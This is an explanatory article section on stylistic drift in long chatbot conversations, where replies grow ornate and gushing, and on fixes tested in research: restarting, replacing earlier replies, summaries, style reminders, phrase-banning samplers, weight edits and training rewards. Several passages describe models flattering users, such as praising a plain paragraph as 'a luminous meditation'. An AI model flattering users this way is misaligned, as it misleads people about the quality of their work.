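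Keeping only the latest exchange preserved quality much better, but it is probably the wrong exchange to keep for reducing stylistic drift. The latest reply is likely to be among the most ornate, and Simhi and colleagues found that it has the most influence on the next one.

### Editing the model's earlier replies

Developers can also keep the user's messages and replace the model's. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, using Laban and Hayashi's tasks, which are given in pieces. After each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

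Shorter context doesn't explain the gain. In 264 of the conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and by 0.069 with the short ones.

The average change was small because gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues picked 60 edits with large effects and ran each three times, and only 72% had the same kind of effect every time. Programming scores fell by 0.133, perhaps because the model no longer had access to the program it had been building.

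That related experiment replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, 58% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, 32% helped and 11% did harm. Replacing an older reply had about the same effect as replacing a recent one. A developer who wants correct answers therefore can't easily tell which replies to remove.

Ornate replies should be easier to spot, and a developer could rewrite them plainly while keeping their facts. Nobody appears to have tested this. Each rewrite would take extra computation, and a model doing the rewriting could add its own mannerisms.

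Crudely replacing earlier replies can also affect the prose. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find GPT-5.2 replies that wrongly carried over something from earlier ones. It flagged 14% of 729 replies, but only six of them for wordy reasoning or stylistic habits. For the three most common problems, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problems disappeared in all 96 cases. This was almost certain to happen, because unrelated text contains nothing relevant to carry over. After one replacement, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The researchers didn't repeat the test for the six stylistic cases.

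Removing context can make a model more repetitive. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's account of a bug in its programming tool. The tool was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive".

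### Summaries

A summary keeps some of the information that a restart loses. In long Claude conversations, Anthropic automatically summarises earlier messages for users on paid plans who have code execution switched on.

If the same model writes the summary, the summary may carry the ornate style forward. The model can copy phrases from the transcript, and it still tends to write with too much emphasis. It might describe a user's paragraph about a shed with a leaking roof as "a luminous meditation on memory." It might also record that the user enjoys lyrical feedback, which it could later treat as an instruction. Once the old replies are gone, the summary may be the only sample of the model's earlier writing left in the context.

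In the closest test, one-sentence summaries of earlier replies cut the length of the next reply by about a quarter. Each model wrote its own summaries, but it saw only one reply at a time, and a single sentence has little room for ornament. A summary of a whole conversation could have a different effect. Researchers could test this by having the same model, a different model and a person each summarise one ornate conversation, then comparing the replies that follow.

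Until someone runs that test, a plain list of facts and decisions seems safer than a prose summary because it gives the model fewer sentences to imitate. The list could, however, encourage the model to write in bullet points.

### Repeating the style request

A user can restate the request for plain prose every few messages. This puts the instruction near the end of the context and adds a recent example of what the user wants, but the earlier ornate replies remain in the context. In tests by Dongre and colleagues, reminders had only a modest effect, which sometimes wore off. In their bullet-point task, they had already told the model to check every constraint before each answer, so a standing request to self-check may not be enough.

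Repetition also takes up space in the context window. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) gave Llama 3 8B a pessimistic persona and a window of 8,192 tokens. They mixed small talk with questions that needed long answers to fill the window quickly, and set the software to drop the oldest text first.

With a single system prompt, the model kept the persona until about turn 36, when the prompt fell out of the context window and the model immediately stopped following it. Repeating the prompt on every turn maintained the persona, but the repeated instructions took up 40% of the window, which was full by turn 23. From then on, each new message pushed out part of the earlier conversation.

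Truncation should produce a sudden failure like this one, but few ordinary chats with recent models grow long enough to be truncated, and software can protect the system prompt from deletion. The experiment also tested whether a model keeps an unusual persona rather than whether it keeps writing plainly.

### Reminders that a product inserts

In 2025 Anthropic began adding a "long conversation reminder" to some Claude chats. Unverified copies posted by users contain instructions for Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's question or idea, and not to use emoji unless asked. They also contain instructions about users' wellbeing. If the copies are accurate, parts of the reminder target the kind of drift that users complain about.

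Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, an undated blog post by a user, says that the software adds the reminder to the end of a user's message when the conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. An instruction there should strongly affect the next reply, but by then the model has already written many replies in the old style.

Some users objected strongly to the reminder. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald argues that it turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic partway through a conversation. He also objects that users can see the system monitoring them, and thinks such mechanisms should be hidden. Codependent AI says that users can't see the reminder in the chat. Fitzgerald's first complaint doesn't depend on who is right, because users would notice the sudden change in Claude's manner either way.

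Nobody seems to have published measurements of how the reminder affects style, but the objections to it suggest that a sudden correction can remove warmth the user valued along with the flattery. The correction is also itself a change in style that the user didn't request. Giving the same instruction from the first message would avoid the sudden change.

According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the standing instructions in Claude's apps don't apply to its API, the interface for developers. A study run through the API may therefore miss their effect on drift, and find more or less of it than people see in the apps.

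### Penalising and banning words

Software can also change which words a model picks, through a general repetition penalty or a more selective method, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), which prevents word sequences that have already recurred in the text from recurring again. Both act directly on copying, but neither distinguishes ornate phrases from plain ones. A penalty could even make the vocabulary fancier, because a model that can't write "lovely" again may write "exquisite". DRY would also miss a repeated frame such as "What a truly lovely revision!" when the adjective and noun change.

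*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) instead targets phrases that a model overuses compared with human writers. The researchers had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared how often words and phrases appeared there and in human text. Gemma 3 12B used "heart hammered ribs" (with small words removed) about 1,200 times as often as people did.

Their Antislop sampler lets the model write until a phrase on the list appears. It then goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

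$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay about tapestries, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times the alternative's, so the sampler lets the word through. In an ordinary story, where other words fit almost as well, the same ban would usually remove it.

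At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, even with 8,000 on the list, and a model acting as judge rated the writing slightly better than before. Blocking the first token of each phrase did much worse, because many harmless words share that token. With 8,000 phrases, this method lowered the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation. It cut the amount of text produced per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000, though few users would need such long lists. It also doesn't catch ornate writing that isn't on the list. Paech and colleagues cite work on translation in which models produced slightly different spellings or related forms of banned words.

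The sampler keeps banned phrases out of the transcript, so it should also stop the model from copying them in later replies. But suppression was measured on single replies, and whether other ornate phrases would replace the banned ones over a long chat is an open question.

Most chatbot users can't run a sampler, so they can only ask the model to avoid certain words. Paech and colleagues warn that this has limited effect and can backfire, because the request puts the unwanted words into the context. An instruction such as "Use short, literal sentences" may therefore work better than a list of forbidden metaphors.

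They also trained models to avoid the listed phrases. Each time the sampler went back, they recorded the unwanted token and some acceptable alternatives, then trained the model to prefer the alternatives. This removed 83 to 92% of the listed phrases from Gemma's writing without slowing generation. In a separate test, models wrote stories of about 30,000 tokens over several turns. The trained versions scored 47.5 to 52.3 for quality, compared with 51.3 for the original. A standard method of preference training reduced the score to between 26.9 and 36.6. So trained suppression needn't damage long writing, but the test didn't measure whether later turns were more ornate than earlier ones.

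### Editing a style direction

Xu and Sheng change a model's style by editing its parameters. They gave a model 10,000 requests, once normally and once with a system prompt describing a style, and averaged the difference in its internal activations. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is the style direction $\hat r$. They then changed each matrix $W$ that writes into the model's main stream of activations:

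$$W' = W \pm \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

The plus sign strengthens the style and the minus sign weakens it, by an amount that depends on $\alpha$. With a minus sign and $\alpha = 1$, the matrix's output has no component along that direction. The edit needs no further training and takes up no space in the context window. In the 8,192-token test, the edited model kept its pessimistic style in more than 98% of replies.

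The edit is less impressive as a substitute for a system prompt in short conversations. In Xu and Sheng's tests of Llama 3 8B, style adherence averaged 99% with the prompt and 95% with the edit across eight styles, although they write that the edit is much more reliable. Quality ratings out of 10 were 7.89 for the original model, 7.62 with the prompt and 7.13 with the edit. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, also fell by more than three points in both models they checked.

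The eight styles included concise, verbose and poetic. A developer could try to reduce drift by weakening a direction for ornate prose, or strengthening one for concise prose, and then checking the replies over a long chat. Xu and Sheng didn't try this. Such an edit to the parameters would also affect people who want a poem. Like the cap on movement along the Assistant Axis, it requires access to the model's internals.

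### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also remove the reward for length, for example by subtracting a penalty for each extra token. But a small remaining preference can have a large effect. In the earlier example where training made 99.7% of replies long, halving the reward difference would lower that share only to about 95%.

Length penalties have side effects too. Clark and colleagues observed that they led models to drop optional words, which makes prose denser but not plainer. Nobody appears to have tested whether a length penalty stops replies from growing over a conversation. The penalty lowers the bias that each reply adds, but doesn't directly reduce how much the model copies from earlier replies. The same is true of removing OpenAI's reward for goblins.

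Training on whole conversations can target the copying. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied models that stick to earlier reasoning after the user has corrected it. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of the errors in failed conversations to the model's earlier replies. They therefore collected conversations in which a model did worse than when it received all the information at once, and rewarded final replies that resembled its single-message answers:

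$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}\big(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t}\big)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $m_t$ is the $t$-th token of a reply with $n$ tokens, $i^{\text{full}}$ is all the user's information in one message, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model would give the tokens if it had never seen its earlier replies. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.5 each has a reward of 0.5. If the last token is carried over from an earlier reply and has a probability of 0.004, the reward falls to 0.1.

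Chen and colleagues report that training with this reward gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning, including on programming after training on maths. They measured reasoning, but the reward should also discourage a mannerism that the model repeats only because it is in the transcript. It wouldn't reduce a mannerism that is already common in the model's first replies.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) presents a training method for models that carry out a series of actions. In the same situation, a model imitates its own earlier actions more when it has a long history than when it has a short one. The method pairs the actions produced under these two conditions and trains the model to prefer the less imitative one, without anyone marking which action is correct. A developer could build similar pairs from chat replies, but the method's effect on prose is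 untested.

### A user who notices the drift at turn 30

Suppose a writer has been revising the paragraph about the garden shed and notices at turn 30, the model's fifteenth reply, that the comments have become gushing. We can use the loop equation to compare ways the writer might respond. With a bias of 0.05 per reply and a carry-over of 0.9, the intensity has reached about 0.40. Suppose also that a style request lowers each reply's intensity by 0.02 while it remains effective. These numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

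| What the writer does | Next reply | Tenth reply from now | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Complains once, and the next reply is completely plain | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Repeats a style request in every message | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Starts a new chat | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Starts a new chat with a lasting style request | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Asking the latest question in a new chat is a useful first test. If the answer there is just as gushing, a style request or a different model is more likely to help than a restart.

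If the same question gets a plainer answer in a new chat, the old transcript is probably causing the drift, and continuing in the new chat removes that cause. A single complaint in the old chat mostly masks the problem, because the model can still copy its earlier gushing replies. Repeated requests for plainer prose limit the drift, but those replies continue to influence the model. Banning a word such as "stunning" would hide only one symptom.

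If the model has been rewriting the paragraph as well as commenting on it, the latest version may be full of the model's metaphors, and pasting it into the new chat would bring the style back. The writer can reduce this risk by pasting the last version they still like, listing the later changes worth keeping in their own words, and asking at the start for short, literal comments. These steps don't remove the model's trained preference for emphasis, which only its developer can change.
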